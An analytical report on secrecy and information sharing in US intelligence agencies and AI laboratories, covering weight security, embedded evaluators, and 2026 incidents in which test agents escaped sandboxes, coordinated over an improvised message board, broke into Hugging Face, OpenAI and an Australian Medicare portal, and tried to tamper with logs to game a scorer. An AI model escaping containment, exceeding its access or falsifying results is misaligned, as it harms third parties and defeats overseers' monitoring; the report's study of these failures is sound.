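In 2026 ProPublica reported that administration officials were also sharing law-enforcement files more freely with the CIA and other intelligence agencies, overriding controls that had protected Americans' privacy for decades. They aimed to fight drug gangs and other criminal groups that President Trump had designated as terrorists.

Much of the dispute concerns one database of some 770 million records. It belonged to a Justice Department office that coordinated major drug and organised-crime cases until the administration closed the office on 30 September 2025. The database is the only central, searchable collection of federal case files on those crimes. It contains FBI files, banking records and material from investigations of labour unions, so it holds information on many people who have done nothing wrong.

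Some administration officials argue that the terrorist designations entitle intelligence agencies to every case file on the named groups. But the limits on those agencies depend on whether the activity is foreign or domestic. After Watergate, Congress reinforced the ban on intelligence agencies gathering information about citizens' domestic activities, because two presidents had used the CIA to spy on protesters. The agencies may generally collect information on Americans only as part of a foreign intelligence investigation. Unlike al-Qaeda, whose members were mostly abroad, the gangs have a large presence in the United States and many more members who are citizens.

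Wyden said that giving intelligence agencies wider access to information about citizens not suspected of any crime "puts Americans' freedoms at risk". He argued that the agencies work in secret, with little supervision by judges. An audit trail can show that an officer opened a file the rules did not allow, but it does not address Wyden's objection to what the rules would allow.

Nearly all the current and former officials who spoke to ProPublica supported better sharing about organised crime, if it protected investigations and privacy. President Obama had complained of gaps in this sharing in 2011, and little had changed since. The officials criticised the administration for acting with little legal debate and almost no notice to Congress. Russell Travers, who had told Congress in 2010 that privacy rules hampered counterterrorism searches, now warned against simply turning on "a spigot".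 He thought the barriers to sharing did harm, but that the government should remove them carefully.

### Pressure to restrict in 2026

While it opened these records, the administration was also trying to stop leaks. On 26 May 2026 it announced that it wanted federal employees with access to sensitive information to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Law360 (Eslinger, 2026). Officials cited leaks about immigration enforcement operations and the release of personal details of about 4,500 Immigration and Customs Enforcement employees. Such agreements are compatible with the order on silos because they discourage disclosure by adding to its consequences, without restricting what employees can open. But they would have done little to deter Teixeira, who was already risking prison.

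The United States also reportedly limited what it would tell its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) about the Russia-Ukraine peace talks, according to an August 2025 article in Novaya Gazeta Europe. Steven Cash, a former CIA officer, feared this would weaken the "common intelligence picture". Ezra Cohen, a former Pentagon intelligence official, played down the change, saying Washington had always kept plenty of information from them.

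The most detailed account of trouble inside the government came from Reuters, in a story published just before the midterm elections of November 2026 and carried as NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*. It relied on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, most of them unnamed. They said that sharing about Iran and other threats had slowed and at times stopped:

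- In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the group under the Director of National Intelligence that combines the views of all 18 agencies.
- The Director's office briefly stopped sending reports to Congress after American military action in Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Its staff had accused lawmakers of leaking.
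- The office stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections in 2025.
- The FBI withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks in late 2025. Its leaders believed the centre had overstepped its authority by looking into the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk.

Few of these stoppages came from a need-to-know rule. The CIA's quarrel with the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, broke out when her staff revoked the clearances of current and former intelligence officials, according to the November story. The dispute centered on a task force she had set up in April 2025, according to an earlier Reuters report carried as Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*. The CIA believed the task force was bypassing the normal procedures for sharing and declassifying intelligence, while Gabbard's officials said the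 CIA kept blocking the task force's access. Both sides were arguing about access rules, but distrust seems to have done more damage than the rules did.

The CIA went on sending intelligence to the council and worked with it on some reports, but it withdrew its analysts from writing the joint assessments. That resembles the failure of 2009, when analysts at two agencies could open the reports on Abdulmutallab but did not put them together. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. An official in the Director's office said that the number of assessments was close to "historic trendlines". That may also be true, because a total does not show which subjects are missing. The CIA said it "participates fully" in the council's work.

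Reuters could not show that the slowdown caused a particular mistake. Beth Sanner, a deputy director of national intelligence in Trump's first term, warned that agencies might "pull back into their stove pipes", but that was a forecast. Officials had begun to repair some of the damage by November. Jay Clayton, who became director in August, had resumed the election briefings, and an intelligence official said the CIA had begun co-writing some of the council's assessments again, according to another version of the story quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*.

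## Secrecy inside AI laboratories

Intelligence agencies mostly guard information they have gathered about other people, while AI companies guard things they have made themselves, some of which a thief could use immediately.

An AI laboratory's most valuable secret is the file containing a model's weights. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a company adjusts during training until the model does its tasks well. The weights hold everything the model has learned, so someone who copied the file and had enough computers could run the model without the company's permission, safeguards or monitoring.

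Companies also guard their training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes this know-how as spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal some of it.

A laboratory's secrets also include what the company knows about its own products, such as the abilities of unreleased models and the causes of accidents it has investigated. Rival companies and foreign governments would like to have all of this information, but regulators, customers and outside scientists also have reasons to want the facts about abilities and accidents.

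### From a staff forum to "tents"

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where staff discussed their latest work. The New York Times, which first reported the breach in July 2024, said the hacker did not reach the systems where the company built and kept its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

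The forum worked much like the intelligence agencies' shared websites, where people post material without knowing who will read it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for leaking other information, a decision he called political.

By 2025 OpenAI had become much stricter. That July, the Financial Times reported on what staff called "information tenting". *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) summarised this as limits on which employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only people whom managers had admitted to the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. A tent is effectively a compartment, but it lacks the catalogue and the right of appeal that Directive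 501 provided.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI's security changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation, training one model on another's answers. Tents are a poor defence against distillation, because anyone who can use the product can collect its answers. They make more sense against a spy on the staff or a repeat of the 2023 intrusion.

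### RAND's security levels

A year before the press reported the tents, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues had tried to say how much protection a model needs. Their RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), sets out five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional criminals looking for easy targets
3. organised cybercrime groups and insiders
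4. routine operations by the most capable state hackers
5. the same states' highest-priority operations

The report also identifies 38 distinct ways an attacker could get at the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Its advice, which would have been familiar to the Pentagon after Manning, is that companies should keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cut the number of people who can reach them and run a programme against insider threats.

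A company can lock away a model's weights and lose little understanding of the model, because researchers can question it all day through a controlled connection without holding a copy of the file. Even so, *Security*, an undated talk that the research group FAR.AI hosted on data centres and model weights, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

Outsiders have to estimate which level a company meets because, as the same speaker noted, no company states it publicly. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this does not mean the company has reached them. Anthropic uses its own scale, and in May 2025 it announced protections aimed at sophisticated attackers other than states. These included more than 100 controls, among them a rule that two people must approve access to weights and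 a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. The standard excluded insiders who already had access to systems that process weights or could request it, the group most like Snowden.

RAND's fifth and highest security level remained an aspiration in 2026. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns that level into requirements for data centres, was only in its first revision that year. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, has proposed a national programme to reach the level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which suggests he does not expect companies to get there alone. OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company stops the process if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a security alert about a model is a false alarm. That rule is much stricter than any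 the Army had when Manning was downloading cables, although it does not show which RAND level the company meets.

Training methods are a harder case. RAND's 2026 report found 44 ways to attack them and proposed five further security levels, which RAND presents as a description of what protection would take, not as rules. Methods spread through conversation, so a company that wants to protect them has to control who talks to whom. But researchers also notice each other's mistakes in those conversations.

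### The case against building in secret

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI the year before, published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kokotajlo expected a company to build such a system and use it internally for some time while the public knew little about it. Only a small group could then judge whether it was safe, and most of the world's experts on the question would not be included. He also feared that whoever controlled the system in secret could use it to take power.

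The few insiders would also be the people whose project a warning would delay. Secrecy also stops them from talking freely with colleagues outside the project, and students in Stasser and Titus's experiments did badly at combining their facts even without that restriction.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in the same month. The paper examined internal deployment, a company's use of its own models for its own work. Rules and outside tests had mostly focused on a model's release, but a company may use its best model for AI research months earlier. Apollo warned that a model secretly working against its developers might influence the design of its successors, and that progress might speed up so much that a few people gained enormous power before anyone outside noticed. It recommended that companies extend their safety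 policies to internal use, control which staff and systems could use a model and for what, and share selected information with governments.

Events since then have made the first worry more concrete. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before any customer had used the model involved. OpenAI had already recognised in its policy that danger can come before release. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the policy commits the company to halt further development at the "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The commitment is voluntary, although European law has required the leading companies to adopt such a policy since August 2025.

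Aschenbrenner made the opposite case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that thousands of people could reach the most important secrets at AI companies, with hardly any vetting or compartmentalization. A foreign intelligence service could recruit, blackmail or trick any of them. He also argued that theft is itself a safety problem, because a company with a secure lead has time to slow down and check its work, and loses that time if a rival steals its methods.

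Kokotajlo doubted that secrecy would keep such a lead. He expected China's government to find out what was happening whether or not the American public did. He pointed to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb and was known to Soviet spies but not to the American public. The comparison is fair, but secrecy that fails against the best spies may still slow them down or stop weaker ones.

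Much of this disagreement shrinks once the secrets are separated, because the two men were mostly worried about different ones.

| Secret | What a thief gains | What a judge of safety needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model itself, free of safeguards | To question the model, seldom to hold the file |
| Training methods | A way to build a similar model | Some of them, to see what behaviour the training rewarded |
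| Abilities of unreleased models | An idea of how far behind it is | All of them |
| Accident findings | Weak points it could exploit | Most of them, though some details can wait until repairs are done |

Training methods are the hard case. To find out whether a model learned to deceive, an outsider may need to see how the company rewarded it during training, and that information is close to what a rival would most like to know.

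An exercise in early 2026 suggests that the last two rows are manageable. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do, got access to each participating company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning). The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report and then wrote a public one. Readers learned more than before from the public version, but it included only the confidential facts that the companies approved.

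### Who may use the strongest models

Since 2026, companies and governments have also had to decide who may use a model. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so access to it raises much the same question as access to a secret.

In April 2026 Anthropic initially limited its Mythos Preview model to around 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, saying that the model was too good at hacking for wider release. It named only 12 of them. The NSA was among the others, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

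The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, was not on the list. Axios reported two days later that Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. In the terms of Directive 501, CISA had discovery without access. Its role seems to give it as good a claim to the model as any, and it is unclear why it was not included.

The White House then blocked a plan to add about 70 companies, partly because officials thought Anthropic lacked the computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Paper secrets never had this limit, because one more reader of a report does not slow down the others. The programme still grew to between 150 and 200 organisations by early June.

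On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, along with a restricted version, Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 also had software that caught dangerous requests and passed them to a weaker model. This resembles a tearline report, and its weakness is that a clever user may be able to get from the public version what is meant to be available only in the restricted one. Amazon's researchers reported a way to do something similar.

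On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to limit both models to US citizens. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The company replied that the trick was narrow and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

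A citizenship rule is a crude form of clearance because it depends on who someone is, not on what their work requires, and this one affected people with strong reasons for access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that parts of the agency had lost the model. An official cited by The Economist's defence editor said these included teams that test the government's own networks for weaknesses, and that their authority to use the model had come through Glasswing. Another person told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions, and IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* said that some American partners had kept the preview model. It is unclear from these accounts how much testing stopped.

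OpenAI restricted access based on what its model could do. On 1 September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

These decisions are easier to reverse than the release of a document. People who use a model remotely never hold its weights. The company can log every request and end access within hours, as Anthropic did, but it can't take back the answers they have already received.

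### Evaluators inside the companies

Restricting the strongest models makes it harder for outsiders to check them. The main proposal of 2026 for addressing this was to give a few outsiders inside access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power and banking.

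They argue that testing a finished model through an outside connection can't show how the company monitors its agents or what those agents are allowed to do. Working on site also permits tighter physical security than sending sensitive material out. They would let evaluators see whatever the evaluators request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. Directive 501 also put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to withhold information.

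They accept that evaluators may learn trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Their remedies include supervision, vetting, limits on what evaluators take off site, and cooling-off periods before they join a rival. Companies worry about this, and METR has now worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The early trials were small. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one person to examine OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that both had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. They also found new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators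 could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting evaluators continuously, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them employee-like access as well. Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group, and was to pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that an open letter from a group of evaluators had opposed embedding firms that have other significant business with the same company. In October Anthropic admitted six METR researchers on broader terms, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cited TechCrunch.

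OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four groups. Two of them published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six researchers | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
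| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Must involve OpenAI if staff without prior approval approach them | Researchers who can provide context |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot block it, and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

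Of the other two groups, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself wrote that its access was not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four projects but objected that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen assessors'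 access. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

Even the wider access at Anthropic has limits. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. American analysts had the same problem in 2009, when they could open more reports than they had time to piece together.

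Even when outside evaluators have formal access, what they learn depends partly on whether employees dare to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but employees who saw the dismissals have much more reason to fear telling an evaluator too much than too little. The 9/11 Commission criticized the same imbalance in 2004.

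Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so publicly. Transluce has promised to list what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A six-week pilot is due to start in early December, so that list should appear in 2027.

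## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and who was told

Between April and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside organisations' computer systems. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had done the same. The break-ins happened while the companies or their contractors were testing the models, not while customers were using them. Several victims had not noticed, so they could learn of the break-in only if the developer told them.

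### How the agents shared what they found

The most serious case began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on what went wrong. It had run the agents in sandboxes, sealed software environments that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. A sandbox is roughly like an analyst's compartment, since it is meant to limit an agent to what its task requires. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full abilities, which left the sandboxes as the main protection.

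The sandboxes failed to keep agents off the internet or to stop them from communicating with each other. Agents turned an internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose into a message board. OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work in its offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

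The message board started on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking any other agent to upload it. By July the agents had a system for sorting messages, sharing tools and settling conflicts. When one agent found login credentials, it posted them and other agents used them.

Unlike Stasser and Titus's students, the agents pooled what they knew, even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. They had two advantages over the students: the board kept each discovery for later agents to find, so nobody had to raise it in conversation, and a scoring program checked the answers.

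Between 11 and 13 July, agents gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of its code. Agents also attacked OpenAI itself, and on 19 July they read 956 of its stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The same day, agents built on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator rights, without exchanging any messages with those agents.

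OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation, put more emphasis on the scoring program. He wrote that the agents had a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the program accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs. On either account, they broke into two companies for the sake of a test result. The attempted tampering also matters for any defence that relies on an audit trail, because the trail is useful only if the insider cannot edit it.

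### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack:

- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found agents getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
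- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the shared service, responders discovered that agents had administrator control of it. They took it offline and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day.

The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Within a day or so, agents had got back onto the internet and built a new message board. The model that did most of the work had trained while the first board was running. That training probably taught it to look for one, though OpenAI did not say so. If the model did learn this, the six-week delay between the first warning and the repair did lasting damage.

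According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July that the message board existed or what the agents' messages meant, although other staff had found it eight days earlier. The analysts in 2009 had failed in much the same way.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reported that OpenAI conceded some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI has since expanded the software that reads its models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and it believes the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In June, however, the test continued after an alert.

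Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The web version of the investigators' report gives a longer period that starts on 26 June, which still leaves out May. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The only public account of the first warning is OpenAI's own.

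### How the two companies joined the facts

Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. The two companies were in contact for three days before either knew that the attacker belonged to OpenAI.

On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's own systems led its staff to Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside the company. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) singled out this moment from OpenAI's August talk. OpenAI went public on 21 July, and a spokesperson said it had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business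 Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety guardrails blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model instead. The guardrails evidently could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its cybersecurity models through a programme for vetted defenders, though access a week earlier might have helped more.

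In OpenAI's July announcement (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." His company hosts openly shared models, so this view is to be expected. Still, Hugging Face's own announcement had given the victim's account of the break-in publicly, where OpenAI's staff could see it.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI then began searching its records for similar behaviour and found a break-in from 18 June (19 June in Australia). An agent researching public medical spending had failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, so it tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got into the server and read some non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

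Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles told reporters that the information was "not particularly sensitive", according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). He was worried because the agent had been denied access to the portal and had found a way in anyway, without being asked to.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traced the notification through almost 100 pages of emails and texts the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. They began checking it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber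 security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September, Australian time, after speaking to Sam Altman. He called OpenAI's delay and its choice of mailbox unacceptable. His government started an inquiry into why its systems had missed the intrusion, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

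The mailbox was a reasonable place to report a software flaw, and the staff who read it dealt with the flaw. But the email also said that an AI agent had broken into a government website, apparently for the first time in Australia, and other people needed to know that. JFrog's case was similar. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker within a day or so, through a routine that security teams have used for years, but it had no comparable routine for telling anyone what its agents were doing.

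### The tests run with Irregular

Anthropic started checking its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. It went through 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations, the earliest from April. It described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The tests belonged to the security company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything around them was a simulation, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier, but these models faced none.

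The break-ins still did real damage. In the worst case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The three models behaved differently once they saw signs that the targets were real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, continued. Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, a research model, stopped. Anthropic rightly warned against reading much into three cases.

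Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular had run that test too and had mistakenly given the model internet access. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta confirmed the hack after The Information, a technology news site, broke the story. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, again in an Irregular test. Willison noted that Irregular had been involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

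### When each party found out

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim was told | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI identified itself on 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
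| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |
| Meta's model at one company | Meta's first statement gave no date | No date given | No date given | 5 August |
| Google's model at three companies | May | No date found | No date found | By early October |

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least 29 of those days before telling Australia, and the rest passed before it noticed. Anthropic told its victims within three days of finding out, but it took about three months to notice the earliest case. Slow detection therefore delayed warnings to the victims more than slow notification did. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback" by how long detection took and said the companies had not been monitoring the models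 in real time.

### Whether the laboratories warned each other

These accounts give no sign that one laboratory privately warned another. OpenAI's account of its response describes its contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and the owners of other affected services, but mentions no rival laboratory. Anthropic learned of the danger when the public did, and it thanked OpenAI for publishing.

An earlier warning would have helped some victims. Anthropic needed only two days to find its own cases once it looked. If OpenAI had told the other companies on 26 May that agents in its sandboxes were getting onto the internet, the organisations Anthropic's models had already breached might have heard by early June instead of late July. Anthropic could also have closed the open connection before any later tests. A warning in May could not have undone the April break-in, and it may have come too late for Google's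 victims as well.

A warning from a rival is less likely to have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI had three warnings of its own and did not stop the tests for more than a couple of days. A report that another company's agents had broken into real businesses might have changed the on-call staff's minds on 27 June, but Anthropic did not yet know about its cases.

Irregular was well placed to pass on warnings because it worked for several of the laboratories. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, nine days before Meta's confirmation. In its post, Anthropic wrote that Irregular was also investigating, but did not say whether Irregular had alerted its other clients.

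The companies had reasons to withhold details, since a full account would have revealed an unreleased model's abilities to rivals and unfixed flaws to attackers. But a useful warning needed very little of that detail. "Check whether agents in your sealed tests are reaching the internet" reveals no training method or flaw. Like a tearline report, such a warning would have passed on what others needed to know and left out the sensitive details.

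### The reasons given for waiting

OpenAI first explained the gap between August and September by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected, as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thought it better to tell people early, even with partial information.

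Kwon began with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Altman had declined to appear. The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The email counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company could have said nothing, but it also shows how much the Australian government depended on the company to report the break-in.

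Sharing partial information does have drawbacks. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said her government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. An early, vague message might have needlessly alarmed people about their medical records. But Services Australia did not need full details to fix the portal. It confirmed the flaw on the second day of checking, and until then anyone else who found it could have used it too.

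OpenAI also had far more to sort through than Anthropic. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of records. It notified organisations in stages, starting with cases in which its models might have got past security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a site, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The Medicare break-in was plainly in the first group, so the staged process does not explain the four-week delay.

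The same review found that agents had also sent some of OpenAI's training and evaluation data to outside services. The company was removing user images that agents had posted to hosting sites. An employee who did this would count as an insider threat, whatever the motive.

Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had breached, though it promised to release one with light cuts. Protecting victims is a good reason to keep their names and weaknesses from the public, but not to delay telling the victims themselves. Meta said it would publish a full account "once we have all the facts".

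No company cited its reputation as a reason, but it probably played a part. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust and that the companies would lose business. A developer can usually avoid this damage by not reporting a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed. The officials the 9/11 Commission criticised had much the same incentive to stay silent.

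### Who should have to report, and what

Companies and governments have begun to change this. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases where its models act without authorisation. Kwon promised that the company would now notify affected parties immediately, though it can change that promise at any time. Australia was considering a legal duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome, and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. In the United States, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to Meta in August arguing that the country could not wait for a worse incident before setting disclosure rules for tests of the strongest models.

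A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers a break-in would have shortened the Medicare delay by up to 29 days. It would not have shortened the 55 days before the discovery, and it might give companies a reason not to look for break-ins. A reporting law would therefore also need to require monitoring.

A reporting rule would also have to cover more than break-ins. On 26 May OpenAI's staff knew that agents were leaving messages for each other and getting onto the internet. They had no known victim to notify, and a law about cyber incidents might not have applied, yet this was the news other laboratories could have used. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such behaviour systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. METR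 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

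## Manipulating the people in an open group

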